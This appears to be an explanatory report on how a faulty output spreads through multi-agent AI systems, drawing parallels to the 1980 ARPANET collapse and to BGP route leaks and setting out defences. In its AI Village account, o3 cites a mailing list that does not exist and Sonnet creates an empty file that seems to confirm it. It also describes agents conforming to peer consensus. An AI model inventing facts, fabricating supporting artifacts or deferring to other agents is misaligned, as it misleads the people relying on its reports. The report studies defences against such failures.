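# Containing a single faulty output as it spreads through networks of AI agents

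## How one faulty output can spread among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading inputs, calling tools such as a search engine or a database, and acting on the results, with little human supervision. Many agents now get part of their input from other agents, so one agent's mistake can turn up in the work of several. Suppose an agent at a furniture company misreads €14,500 as €1,450 on a supplier's invoice and saves the wrong figure in a data store that the company's other agents use. A second agent uses the figure to draft a budget, a third puts it in a letter to the bank, and a fourth orders ten times the usual stock because the price looks so good. None of the three opens the invoice. An employee who checks the budget against the letter will find the same wrong figure in both.

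Something similar happened in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which AI agents pursue shared goals. The agents are connected by a group chat, email, Google Docs and memory files, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that o3 told Anthropic's Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file named as if it held 93 contacts. All four agents then spent four days looking for the list. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the team's own assessment that the false claim reached every agent and wasted more than eight hours. The team attributed this to the agents' habit of agreeing with each other.

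The empty file probably helped the error spread. Before Sonnet created it, the list existed only as a remark in a chat. Afterwards, an agent that looked for the list could find a file with the right name.

### Items, adoption and channels

A faulty item is one wrong message, record, tool result or file, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. An agent adopts the item when its own output relies on it. From then on the agent is an affected agent, and the output is a derived item, like the budget and the letter above. An agent that receives or even quotes the item without relying on it is unaffected, such as one that compares the figure with the invoice and reports the mismatch.

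*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites an experiment by Barrak which suggests that agents miss most of the errors passed to them, even though they could in principle catch them. The experiment ran a planner, an executor and a critic in sequence, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure.

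An agent can adopt a faulty item even when it behaves correctly given what it reads. Wang and Saxena (2026) call this "propagation without compromise" in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Examining the furniture company's four agents one by one would reveal a defect only in the first.

A channel is a route by which one agent's output becomes another's input. The three main channels differ in who writes to them, who reads from them and how long the output lasts.

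An agent's message usually has only a few addressees, but in a group chat everyone reads it. Wang and Saxena give the example of StockAgent, a simulated stock market with a forum where every agent reads every post. A message lasts as long as it stays in the recipient's context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Once the conversation ends, the message is lost unless an agent has written it down.

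Shared memory is a store that several agents write to and later read from. An entry stays there until someone corrects or deletes it, and its readers can't be predicted because they may include agents that nobody has started yet. Wang and Saxena audited seven trading-agent code releases and found that four wrote to such stores without validating the entries. Shared storage can also link agents that nobody meant to link. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom built systems of explicitly connected agents, but assistants working for different employees could still interact through the same documents, calendars and codebases.

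A tool output is what a search, database, program or file returns to the agent that called it. Only that agent reads that particular result, which is lost along with the agent's context, but the source remains and will give the same wrong answer to the next caller. The source is often another agent's work. In StockAgent, the market price is the price of the last completed trade, so one agent's order changes the price every other agent sees.

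The channels through which a faulty output spreads can overlap. For example, a shared file that an agent finds through a search tool is both shared memory and a tool output. People can also spread a faulty output when they paste an agent's summary into a report that other agents will read.

### What "cascading failure" covers

The spread of a faulty output among agents is usually called cascading failure, though the term is too broad. "Cascading Failures" is item ASI08 on a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications, released in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the risk as "False signals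 cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact." *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by the list's co-lead, gives a fuller definition: "A single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents, amplifying harm". The entry therefore covers honest errors as well as attacks. As SC Media reported, it concerns the amplification of a defect, and the defect itself may belong under another heading.

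"A single fault" can mean a wrong statement or a server failure, and these spread differently. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of risks in a popular open-source agent framework, uses one heading for both unverified information that agents save and later trust and loops that exhaust a system's resources.

When agents copy a faulty output, they pass its error on. For example, if one agent misreads an invoice and other agents copy the error into a budget and a letter, both documents will be wrong even if those agents make no mistakes of their own.

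An overload spreads when work moves from a failed server to the others. For example, three servers can each handle 100 requests a second and are each handling 80. When one stops, its 80 requests are split between the other two, which then each receive 120 and stop as well. Every request was valid, and no server received a false statement. Less traffic and a restart will fix an overload, but neither corrects the misread figure, which is still in the store when the agents come back. Copying a false output can also cause an outage. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents downstream accept the alert and shut down healthy systems.

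Agents can make the same mistake without passing it to one another. For example, ten agents that run the same model may all misread a smudged invoice in the same way. Reid and colleagues therefore separate cascading errors from "false consensus", in which agents settle on a shared wrong answer, sometimes only because they share a model.

Using different models helps less than one would hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different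 companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind over 568 questions.

How surprising this is depends on how often one expects independent models to agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that even two unconnected models will agree more than a simple baseline predicts, because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The agreement in the leaderboard figures may likewise partly reflect that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The cause matters less to someone running a network of agents, because five agents that agree may amount to far fewer than five independent checks either way.

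One way to tell whether agents copied an error or made it independently is to stop them from communicating and give each the task afresh. A copied error should disappear, while an independent one will return, as when coding models separately invent the same non-existent software package. Copying and shared weaknesses also reinforce each other, because an agent is a poor judge of another's output when both have the same blind spot.

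### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Wang and Saxena carry the idea over to agents in its simplest form:

R = k · p

The average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect is R = kp, where k is the fan-out, the number of agents that read one output, and p is the probability that a reader adopts the faulty item and passes it on in its own output. If ten agents read each output and three in ten adopt the item and pass it on, R is 3. The spread can keep growing when R is above 1, but when R is below 1 it dies out after affecting an average of 1/(1 − R) agents, including the first.

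For example, if four other agents each read an affected agent's output once, and each adopts the faulty item with probability 0.5, then each affected agent passes the item to an average of R = 4 × 0.5 = 2 others. The number of newly affected agents therefore doubles every round, on average.

| Round | Newly affected agents | Running total | Agents that read the new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
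| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 64 |

After round n the total is 2^(n+1) − 1. A round is one step of reading and writing, which takes seconds in a chat but perhaps weeks in a store that agents rarely read.

R is the product of fan-out and adoption probability, so halving either one lowers R from 2 to 1. If the adoption probability were 0.2 and fan-out stayed the same, R would be 0.8 and an error would affect five agents on average before it died out. An operator who halves the adoption probability but doubles the number of readers leaves R unchanged.

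The table gives averages, and a single run can go otherwise. There is a 1 in 16 chance that all four of the first readers reject the item, and then nothing spreads. To find the chance q that the spread dies out sooner or later, Wang and Saxena use a branching process, a standard model of family trees. The spread from one agent dies out if every one of its k readers either rejects the item, with probability 1 − p, or adopts it and starts a line that itself dies out, with probability pq. Hence

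q = (1 − p + pq)^k

and the answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. For k = 4 and p = 0.5 it is about 0.09, so roughly one faulty item in eleven fizzles out by luck and the others keep spreading. R does not fix this chance by itself. Twenty readers who each adopt with probability 0.1 also give R = 2, but then q is about 0.18.

The example assumes that no agent encounters the item twice, which requires a network much larger than 31 agents. The 15 agents affected by round 3 have 60 readers between them, so the network needs at least 61 members even if none of those readers overlap, and many more if readers are drawn at random. In a smaller network the readers overlap and growth slows, which is why Wang and Saxena offer the formula only for the early phase of spread.

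Repeated exposure can also help an error spread. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias in language models, which tend to move towards whatever their peers appear to agree on, so an agent that rejects a figure once may accept it from a third peer. The example also assumes that every agent has the same fan-out and decides independently, and that nobody notices the error. Real networks have hubs, so the condition for growth also depends on the network's shape. Agents that share a model will tend to accept or reject an item together, which makes both a quick end and a wide spread more likely than the formula implies.

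### Where the defences act

Circuit breakers, quarantine and provenance each act on a different part of this process. A circuit breaker shuts a channel automatically when a measured signal, such as the number of alerts an agent sends per minute, crosses a limit. While the channel is shut, its fan-out is zero. The breaker works without checking whether any message is true, so it blocks correct messages along with wrong ones.

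Quarantine holds back an item, or the agent that produced it, until a check is complete. If the company had held the first agent's figure until someone compared it with the invoice, the total would have stayed at 1. Quarantine therefore depends on the accuracy of the check. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers, it marked wrong answers as right wherever it made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

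Provenance is a record of where an item came from and which earlier items went into it. It can lower adoption of a faulty figure, because a reader can discount a figure that has no source. It also helps with corrections after the figure has spread. If an employee at the furniture company corrects the figure in the store, the budget, the letter and the stock order stay wrong, and without provenance the employee has no list of what else to withdraw.

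## The ARPANET routing collapse of October 1980

On 27 October 1980, a few wrong bits in one short message disabled the whole ARPANET for several hours. The ARPANET was the US Defense Department's forerunner of the internet, and by then it had thousands of users. Eric Rosen of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that ran the network, traced the failure from the first symptoms to the cause in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981, RFC 789). The network's machines were far simpler than AI agents, so readers can follow the spread step by step.

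### How an update reached every machine

ARPANET users worked on host computers, each connected to a small switching computer called an Interface Message Processor (IMP). The IMPs passed packets of data to one another over leased lines. They chose routes based on which lines were working and how slow each one was, so every IMP sent out a routing update at least once a minute, listing its working neighbours and the average delay on the line to each.

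Each IMP worked out its routes from its own copy of this information. If two copies disagreed, the IMPs might send packets round in circles. In *ARPANET Routing Algorithm Improvements* (1978), McQuillan, Rosen and colleagues warned that a single lost update could start such a circle and cripple the network, and they designed the system to make sure updates arrived. An IMP that accepted a new update sent it to all its neighbours, including the one that had sent it. The returning copy served as a receipt. If no receipt came within about a tenth of a second, the IMP sent the update again.

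This method, called flooding, usually carried an update to every IMP in about 100 milliseconds. It works like the spread of a faulty item among agents, except that the probability of adoption is close to 1. A flood ends because each IMP accepts an update only once and discards further copies. The scheme therefore depended on the IMPs' ability to distinguish new updates from old ones.

### Three numbers in a circle

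For this purpose each update carried a sequence number from 0 to 63, which takes six binary digits, or bits. An IMP raised the number by one for each update it produced and went back to 0 after 63. Because of this return to 0, a larger number was not always a newer one: an update numbered 2 would normally be newer than one numbered 62. The IMPs used the following rule. Update n is later than update m if

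- n > m and n − m ≤ 32, or
- n < m and m − n > 32.

The 64 numbers form a circle, like the numbers on a clock face. The later of two numbers is the one less than half a turn clockwise from the other. If they are exactly half a turn apart, the larger counts as later.

No IMP could produce more than twelve updates a minute, so it took more than two and a half minutes to get halfway through the cycle of sequence numbers. Old updates normally stopped circulating within a fraction of a second, so two updates from the same IMP that were half a cycle apart should never have been circulating at the same time.

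During the outage, BBN's engineers copied the memory of several IMPs and found almost all the buffers, the memory set aside for packets, full of routing updates waiting to be processed. All the updates came from one machine, IMP 50, and they had only three sequence numbers, which repeated in the order 8, 40, 44.

| Sequence number | In binary | Counts as later than | Because |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 001000 | 44 | 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32 |
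| 40 | 101000 | 8 | 40 − 8 = 32, which is at most 32 |
| 44 | 101100 | 40 | 44 − 40 = 4, which is at most 32 |

An IMP that held update 8 accepted update 40 as newer, then 44, and then 8 again. Each time, it sent copies to all its neighbours, which did the same. A later update was always on its way, so the updates kept circulating indefinitely.

This took three numbers because, under the rule, two numbers can never each be later than the other. Andrew Malis, recalling the repair decades later in *early networking* (2024), described a slightly simpler fault in which updates half the number range apart kept replacing each other. The numbers 8 and 40 are exactly half the range apart, but without 44 the replacements would have stopped at 40.

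The three updates were most likely copies of a single update, number 44, whose number had twice lost a bit because of faulty memory. Removing one bit from the binary form of 44 gives 40, and removing one bit from 40 gives 8. Apart from their numbers, the three updates were identical. The original could instead have been number 8, with two bits added, but dropped bits were much more common in these machines. Rosen and the other engineers had first suspected that the clock in IMP 50 was running ten or a hundred times too fast, making the machine go through the numbers too quickly.

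The hardware evidence was consistent with this explanation. IMP 50 had malfunctioned just before the outage and was off the network throughout the outage. Its neighbour, IMP 29, was still running but dropping bits.

Only the sequence numbers in the updates were wrong, and according to Rosen, the IMPs went on computing correct and consistent routes. They failed because routing had priority over other work, and handling the endlessly copied updates used up their processor time and buffers. Neighbouring IMPs regularly exchanged short messages to confirm that the line between them worked. Without free buffers they could not receive these messages, so they declared working lines dead. Users who tried to reach a distant host got the message "net trouble".

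### Why the safeguards missed it

The engineers had tried hard to protect the IMPs against damaged updates. One protection was a checksum, a number calculated from a packet's contents and sent with it. The receiving IMP repeated the calculation, and a mismatch meant the packet had changed on the way.

The gap arose when an IMP sent an update a second time, because it rebuilt the packet from tables in its memory instead of keeping the original. McQuillan and colleagues had presented this as an advantage, since memory was scarce. But if a bit had dropped out of the table in the meantime, the rebuilt packet contained the wrong number and a new checksum that matched it, so every later check would pass.

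A checksum on the tables would have reduced the risk of undetected corruption. Rosen explained that an IMP would have had to recalculate it every time it used a table, taking a lot of processor time or memory to prevent a problem that might come up once a year. That estimate was reasonable, as this was the first such failure in a year and a half.

The IMPs also had a hardware parity check that should have detected a single dropped bit in memory. The operators had turned it off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until someone went to the site and restarted it.

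The limit of twelve updates a minute was meant to stop routing from taking up too much of the machines' time. It restricted how often an IMP could produce updates, but not how often it could accept and forward existing ones. IMP 50 was down and producing no updates, so the limit had no effect on it.

A time limit on old updates did not help either. In 1978 McQuillan and colleagues had rejected one scheme because an old update could circle the network indefinitely, and they instead made each update expire at a set age. That age counted only the time an update spent in an IMP's tables, not the time it spent travelling, which is normally tiny by comparison. In the collapse, a later update replaced each one soon after it arrived, so the copies probably never stayed in one table long enough to expire.

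Perlman says in *Myths, Missteps, and Folklore in Protocol Design* that the algorithm had been "proven correct". Such a proof covers only the states the algorithm can reach when the machines store their numbers correctly, and those states did not include having three such updates in circulation at once.

Later designs closed part of the checksum gap. *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness* (Perlman, 1988) describes how, in Digital Equipment Corporation's networks, the machine that produced routing information calculated the checksum, and the machines that forwarded it left the checksum unchanged. If a bit changed inside a forwarding machine, the checksum no longer matched. But a checksum protects only the fields it covers. OSPF, a widely used routing protocol, leaves a record's age out of the checksum, since routers have to keep updating it. A presentation to the IETF, the internet's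 main standards body, showed that a router with a faulty timer can mark a good record as expired, and other routers then replace their correct copies with the expired one.

### Repairing a network through itself

Phone calls from around the country were BBN's first sign that the trouble was throughout the network. Some IMPs accepted dial-up connections from terminals, so the engineers dialed into them and found that they were running but had lost their lines to other IMPs.

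They also restarted several IMPs in their own building. Each one worked well until they connected it to the rest of the network, then failed like the others. A restart cleared the machine's tables, but its neighbours still had the three updates and sent them again. Taking lines out of service gave little protection. Before allowing user data over a recovering line, IMPs exchanged routing updates for 60 seconds, during which a restarted machine could receive the bad updates.

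This relapse suggested that something was circulating in the network. Rosen reported that the engineers took no more than an hour to work out a fix, a patch that made every IMP discard any update from IMP 50. Unlike a restart, the patch kept an IMP from accepting those updates again, so the engineers could patch the machines one at a time.

Getting the patch to the machines took much longer. Most IMPs were in unstaffed rooms, and BBN could control them only over the network. Sending a patch to all of them normally took minutes, but over the failing network it could take three or four hours. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 27th* puts the whole outage at four hours. If so, most of it came after the engineers had found the solution. According to Perlman, once all the machines had the patch, the engineers had to reload the original program on each one.

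The people repairing the network were lucky in several ways. IMP 50 was already down, so nobody lost anything when the patch made the other IMPs ignore its updates. Had it been working, the patch would also have blocked its genuine updates. McQuillan and colleagues had been wary of any scheme that made IMPs ignore updates, because they feared the IMPs' maps of the network would stop matching. Perlman pointed out that all the IMPs ran identical software on identical hardware, and that the people making the repair had designed the network's protocol. On a network of machines from many makers, each make would have needed its own patch, written by someone who knew its code well.

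Restarting every IMP at once would have ended the trouble immediately, because no machine would have had a copy of the faulty updates left to pass on, but BBN had no way to do this.

### A narrow fix and a general one

To prevent a recurrence, BBN decided to change the rule from "at most 32" to "less than 32". The numbers 8 and 40 differ by exactly 32, so under the new rule neither is later than the other. An IMP holding 40 can still replace it with 44, and then with 8. But an IMP holding 8 discards both 40 and 44, so the flood dies out.

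The new rule also handles any update whose number only loses bits, one after another. The leading bit is worth 32, so every version that still has it is larger than every version without it by at least 32. The larger version therefore never counts as later, so the versions cannot form a circle.

Rosen gave no guarantee against related failures, and one is easy to construct. Suppose the memory first drops the bit worth 8 from update 44, which gives 36. That bit then returns, as dropped bits sometimes do, and the memory drops the bits worth 32 and 4, which gives 8. Under the corrected rule, 44 is later than 36 by 8, 36 is later than 8 by 28, and 8 is later than 44 because they differ by 36, so the three updates form a circle. Malis remembered a stricter repair, in which an IMP accepted only numbers within a limited window ahead of the last one.

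Rosen considered the details of the routing rule almost incidental. A high-priority process had used so many resources that other processes could not run, and a different fault in a different process could do the same. He thought the IMPs needed a way to detect excessive resource use, whatever the cause. An IMP that detected it would automatically enter its "loader/dumper", a basic state in which it carried no traffic but the control centre could still reload and restart it. If all the IMPs had done so on 27 October, BBN could have cleared and restarted them much more quickly.

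This was an early proposal for what is now called a circuit breaker. Its obvious weakness was that Rosen assumed the alarm would not go off without cause, when false alarms were why the operators had turned off the parity check. The proposed response was at least milder, because a machine in its loader/dumper did not need a visit. The next generation of IMPs was to enter the same state when the hardware detected a memory error it could not correct.

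Much the same failure happened in July 2008, when Amazon's S3 storage service stopped working for about eight hours. In All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008), Amazon's chief technology officer blamed single-bit corruption in messages that the servers used to tell each other about the state of the system. The servers spread these messages by "gossip", in which each server passes on what it has received to others. Amazon said, in an explanation quoted by Data Center Knowledge, that the damaged messages were still intelligible but contained wrong information. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Explains Why S3 Went Down* (2008), the messages had no checksum, the servers became too busy exchanging them to serve customers, and Amazon recovered by shutting the whole system down. BBN could not shut down the IMPs in the same way.

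### The same failure in shared memory

Shared memory can fail in similar ways. Suppose the first agent at the furniture company reads the invoice correctly, and an employee confirms the figure of €14,500 before it enters the store. A week later, another agent shortens the store's older entries to save space and writes €1,450. The employee checked the original figure, but nobody has compared the new one with the invoice. If the entry is still labelled "confirmed", the wrong figure appears to have been checked, much as the rebuilt packet's new checksum made a wrong number appear correct.

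Agents can also disagree about which version is the latest. Say an employee corrects the entry, but an agent that read it earlier still has €1,450 in its context window. An hour later that agent saves its notes, and the wrong figure now has the most recent date. If the other agents always prefer the newest entry, they will return to the wrong figure. The date shows when an agent wrote the entry, which may be long after anyone last checked the invoice. Two agents that each restore their own version could keep overwriting each other for as long as they run.

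Restarting the agents does not help while the wrong figure is still in the store. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* describes the same problem in older fault-tolerant systems, where a backup computer takes over the failed machine's data, including the corrupted part, and soon fails too. The operator has to correct the store first or make the agents reject the entry. Posting a warning in the same store may not be enough, since an agent can overwrite it or leave it out of a summary. An operator who can reach the agents only through the channel that is spreading the error has the same problem BBN had.

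The comparison fails in one respect, because agents paraphrase what they pass on. IMPs forwarded an update's contents word for word, and each copy named IMP 50 as its source, so the engineers could recognise three versions of one message and block them all with a single short instruction. An agent may restate the wrong price as a budget total, or as a remark that the supplier has become remarkably cheap, and a filter that looks for "€1,450" will find neither.

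Agents have one advantage over the IMPs, which could not check whether an update from a machine that was down made sense. An agent that opens the invoice can judge what it says, reject the figure and stop the spread. But errors that do get through have longer-lasting effects. The ARPANET had no lasting damage once its machines were running again, whereas the furniture company would still have its surplus stock.

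## Route leaks between internet providers

BBN could end the ARPANET collapse with a single patch because it ran every machine. Nobody can do that on today's internet, which is made up of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. Each operator decides which routes to accept from its neighbours and which to pass on, so how far a mistake spreads depends on the other operators.

### How networks learn routes

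Engineers call each of these networks an autonomous system (AS) and identify it by a number. Neighbouring networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. An announcement contains a block of addresses and an AS path, the list of networks that have passed the announcement on. Suppose Cloudflare, a company that delivers other companies' websites, announces a block to its internet provider. The provider adds its number to the path and announces the block to its neighbours, which do the same. Traffic for those addresses then travels back along the path to Cloudflare.

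The blocks come in different sizes. An address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has 32 bits. A block ending in "/20" contains every address with the same first 20 bits. The other 12 bits can vary, so the block has 2^12 = 4,096 addresses. A "/21" has half as many. If a router knows a route for a /20 and another for a /21 inside it, it uses the /21 route for every address in the /21. It compares path lengths only when two routes cover exactly the same block. A router will therefore use a wrong /21 route over a correct /20 route, no matter how long the wrong path is or how many neighbours announce the correct one.

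Business relationships between networks determine where a route should be announced. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while two peers exchange traffic, usually without payment. A network announces its own addresses and its customers' addresses to everyone, but it should announce routes learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers. A network that breaks this rule causes a route leak. RFC 7908, an IETF document quoted in *BGP Role model* (Herdes, Xygkou and Zhang), defines a route leak as the "propagation of routing announcements beyond their intended scope".

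The leaker is often a customer that announces one provider's routes to another provider. It thereby offers to carry traffic between two much larger networks, although nobody pays it to do so and its lines may be too small. The route can still be accurate, in that traffic sent along it would arrive if the lines had enough capacity.

### The leak of 24 June 2019

DQE Communications, an internet provider in Pennsylvania, was using a "BGP optimiser", software that splits blocks of IP addresses into smaller ones so that an operator can steer traffic more finely inside its own network. According to Cloudflare's *How Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts of the Internet*, the optimiser split Cloudflare's block 104.20.0.0/20 into 104.20.0.0/21 and 104.20.8.0/21. The routes to these smaller blocks should have stayed inside DQE's network, but they reached much of the world in a few steps.

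| Network | Heard the route from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | – | Announced the /20 |
| Level 3 or Cogent, large providers | Cloudflare, a customer | Passed the /20 on |
| DQE | Level 3 or Cogent | Split the /20 and announced the two /21s to a customer |
| Allegheny Technologies, a metals company | DQE, a provider | Announced the /21s to Verizon, its other provider |
| Verizon | Allegheny, a customer | Accepted the /21s and announced them to other large networks |

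Strictly speaking, the leak happened at the fourth step. Levy (2019), in *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts*, reconstructed the steps from public archives of BGP announcements. All the leaked paths ended with Cloudflare's number as the origin, although Cloudflare had never announced the smaller blocks. The optimiser had generated the routes and kept Cloudflare as the origin.

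In *CloudFlare issues?*, a message to a network operators' mailing list that day, Toonk (2019) counted about 20,000 affected address blocks belonging to 2,400 networks, including Amazon, Facebook and Apple. Levy found at least 101 Cloudflare routes in the archives. The leak lasted just over two hours, and at its worst Cloudflare lost about 15% of its global traffic. Networks that had copied the false routes sent more traffic to DQE and Allegheny than the two could carry.

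Levy found that the leak also disrupted Telecom Italia's traffic, although the company had a direct link to Cloudflare. Routers choose a more specific route even over a direct connection.

AT&T, NTT and Telia, three of the largest networks, did not spread the leak. They are tier 1 networks, a small group whose members all connect directly to one another, so none has a reason to reach a second member through a third. The three rejected any route from one tier 1 network whose path later passed through another. This rule blocked the leaked routes, whose paths went through Verizon and then Level 3 or Cogent, all tier 1 networks. AT&T's traffic graph showed no disturbance.

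Cloudflare's engineers ended the leak by phoning DQE, which stopped announcing the routes to Allegheny. Verizon still had not answered their calls and emails eight hours later. When a BGP router stops announcing a route, it sends its neighbours a withdrawal, which they pass on, so a correction at the source should remove the copies. That doesn't always happen. In April 1997, a router at a small American provider, AS 7007, announced specific routes for much of the internet, and bad routes lingered in other networks after the provider had disconnected the router.

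### A leak with a true origin

Cloudflare blamed Verizon's missing filters on "sloppiness or laziness". In January 2026, Cloudflare caused a leak itself, which *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) explains in detail.

Cloudflare wanted its Miami data centre to stop announcing addresses that belonged to its data centre in Bogotá. A rule on the Miami router allowed it to announce internal routes that were on a list of Bogotá addresses. Cloudflare deleted the list, but the remaining rule allowed the router to announce every internal route. On this router, "internal" included routes that Cloudflare had learned from its peers and shared among its own machines, so the router announced far more routes than before.

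An automated system applied the change to the one router at 20:25 UTC. The network team began investigating 15 minutes later, and after another ten minutes an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation so that it could not apply the change again. In the meantime the link between Miami and Atlanta became congested. Cloudflare's firewalls also discarded traffic meant for other networks, about 12 gigabits per second at the peak. (A month later another faulty change had the opposite effect and withdrew routes that Cloudflare's customers needed, as Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*.)

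One of the leaked paths ran from Meta, the owner of Facebook, through Cloudflare to Lumen, formerly Level 3. Meta was the real origin and had given Cloudflare the route as a peer, but Cloudflare was not supposed to offer it to its provider, Lumen. The archives also show Telia, now Arelion, passing the route on. Telia's filter had worked in 2019 because there was a second tier 1 network behind Verizon, but this time there was none behind Lumen.

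### Counting routes and listing customers

The simplest defence against a leak is to limit the number of routes a router accepts from one neighbour. If the neighbour exceeds the limit, the router closes the connection. Levy found a single registered route for Allegheny, so a limit of even a few hundred would have cut Allegheny off when the 20,000 routes arrived. This circuit breaker only counts routes, so a leak of a few routes gets through.

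The limit is hard to set for a neighbour that normally sends many routes. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators set it loosely because a tight limit disconnects a network that is merely growing. The risk of a flood of routes is greater in IPv6, the newer addressing system, because its blocks are so large. A network holding a single /29 can announce 2^(48−29) = 524,288 /48s, while the whole IPv6 routing table has about 219,000 entries. The paper suggests that an operator's only protection against such a flood is the limit, which may not be enough.

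A provider can also check which routes a customer announces. Networks use shared registries to list the addresses and customers they expect to announce, and a provider can turn those entries into a filter. Levy found such a list for DQE and its customers. It included Allegheny but not Cloudflare or any of the other leaked networks, so Verizon would have rejected the leaked routes if it had filtered routes using the list.

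These filters are only as reliable as the registries, which Servillo and colleagues call inconsistently maintained. They also work best on routes from customers, because a customer should announce only a limited set. A provider may legitimately send its customers a route to any destination, so customers have no short list to check it against.

### Signed records of origin

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) replaces the registry's unsigned entries with cryptographically signed ones. The holder of an address block signs a record of which network may originate it and the smallest piece of it that network may announce. A router that checks a route against these records finds a match, a conflict, or no record.

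Cloudflare's records allowed nothing smaller than a /20, so all the /21s that the optimiser had made from those blocks conflicted with them. AT&T was already rejecting conflicting routes in 2019. The check also catches routes with the wrong origin. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) describes how Pakistan Telecom, trying to block YouTube within Pakistan in 2008, announced a smaller block within the site's address range. With suitable records, a router could reject such a route for both its size and its origin.

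An origin check would not catch the leak of January 2026, because Meta was entitled to originate its own addresses and the record does not list who may carry the route afterwards. For the same reason, an attacker can get past the check by forging a path that ends at the true origin.

In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide matched a signed record, 37.7% had no record and 2.0% conflicted with one, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. The data company IPinfo, counting separately, put coverage at 70% in October, up from 54% a year earlier. Records protect traffic only where routers check them. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no checking and only 12.3% had full protection.

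### A mark for customers only

Operators have long been able to mark a route to ask neighbours not to pass it on. Levy thought such a mark would have greatly reduced the 2019 leak. But *RFC 9234* notes that these marks depend on each operator's configuration, and that nothing checks whether the configuration is right.

RFC 9234 makes the marking automatic. When two routers connect, each declares its role, such as customer, provider or peer. If the roles don't fit together, for example if one side declares itself a customer and the other a peer, the routers refuse the connection. This reveals a misunderstanding between two companies before it can cause a leak.

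The roles determine when a router attaches the "only to customer" mark. The first time a network announces a route to a peer or a customer, its router adds the mark along with its own AS number. If it doesn't, the receiving router adds the mark. From then on the route may go only to customers, so a provider that receives a marked route from a customer can identify it as a leak.

In 2019, Allegheny could have stopped the leak alone. Its router would have marked the routes when they arrived from DQE, a provider, and then refused to announce them to Verizon. Verizon could have stopped the leak only if DQE, or a network before DQE, had added the mark, because an unmarked route from a customer looks normal. In 2026, Cloudflare's own router would have marked Meta's routes as coming from a peer and refused to announce them to Lumen, despite the faulty rule. After the leak, Herdes and Strickx wrote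 that Cloudflare was preparing to introduce the roles, and Herdes and colleagues reported that it had begun to do so by August 2026.

The mark must stay attached as an announcement spreads, but it is often lost. Herdes and colleagues announced two test blocks with the mark attached and looked for it in public archives. It was missing from 33.1% of the IPv4 paths and 17% of the IPv6 paths. Two tier 1 networks, Arelion and GTT, appeared in 96.6% of the IPv4 paths that lacked the mark. Both companies confirmed that they were removing it deliberately, as a precaution after earlier incidents with malformed announcements.

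The networks that removed the mark had reason to be cautious about unfamiliar fields. Servillo and colleagues report that in May 2025 a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out an announcement with a corrupted attribute, an optional field like the mark. Some makes of router discarded the field and others passed it on unchanged, while Arista routers reset their connections. More than 150,000 updates passed through the routing system within ten seconds. Removing unfamiliar fields prevents that kind of spread, but removing the mark also deprived every network further along of a defence against leaks. Arelion began keeping the mark after Herdes and colleagues contacted it, but GTT was still removing it in August 2026.

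Few networks set the mark. Over three months, Cloudflare saw it from 67 of its thousands of neighbours, and only five of the 13 router systems that Herdes and colleagues listed supported it. The mark is also unsigned, so it works against accidents but not against someone who deliberately deletes it.

### Authorising the path

With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), each network signs a list of its providers, much as RPKI uses signed records for origins. A router can then use these lists to check the AS path. A permitted path climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between two peers, and then descends from provider to customer. If the path climbs again after descending, the route has leaked.

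Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues (2026), in *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects*, turn this into a calculation. Let N be the number of networks in the path. Let U be the longest climb from the origin that the signed records do not rule out, and D the same for a climb from the receiving end, both counted in networks. The path is invalid if

U + D < N

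A route from a customer or a peer should only have climbed, so in that case D is 0.

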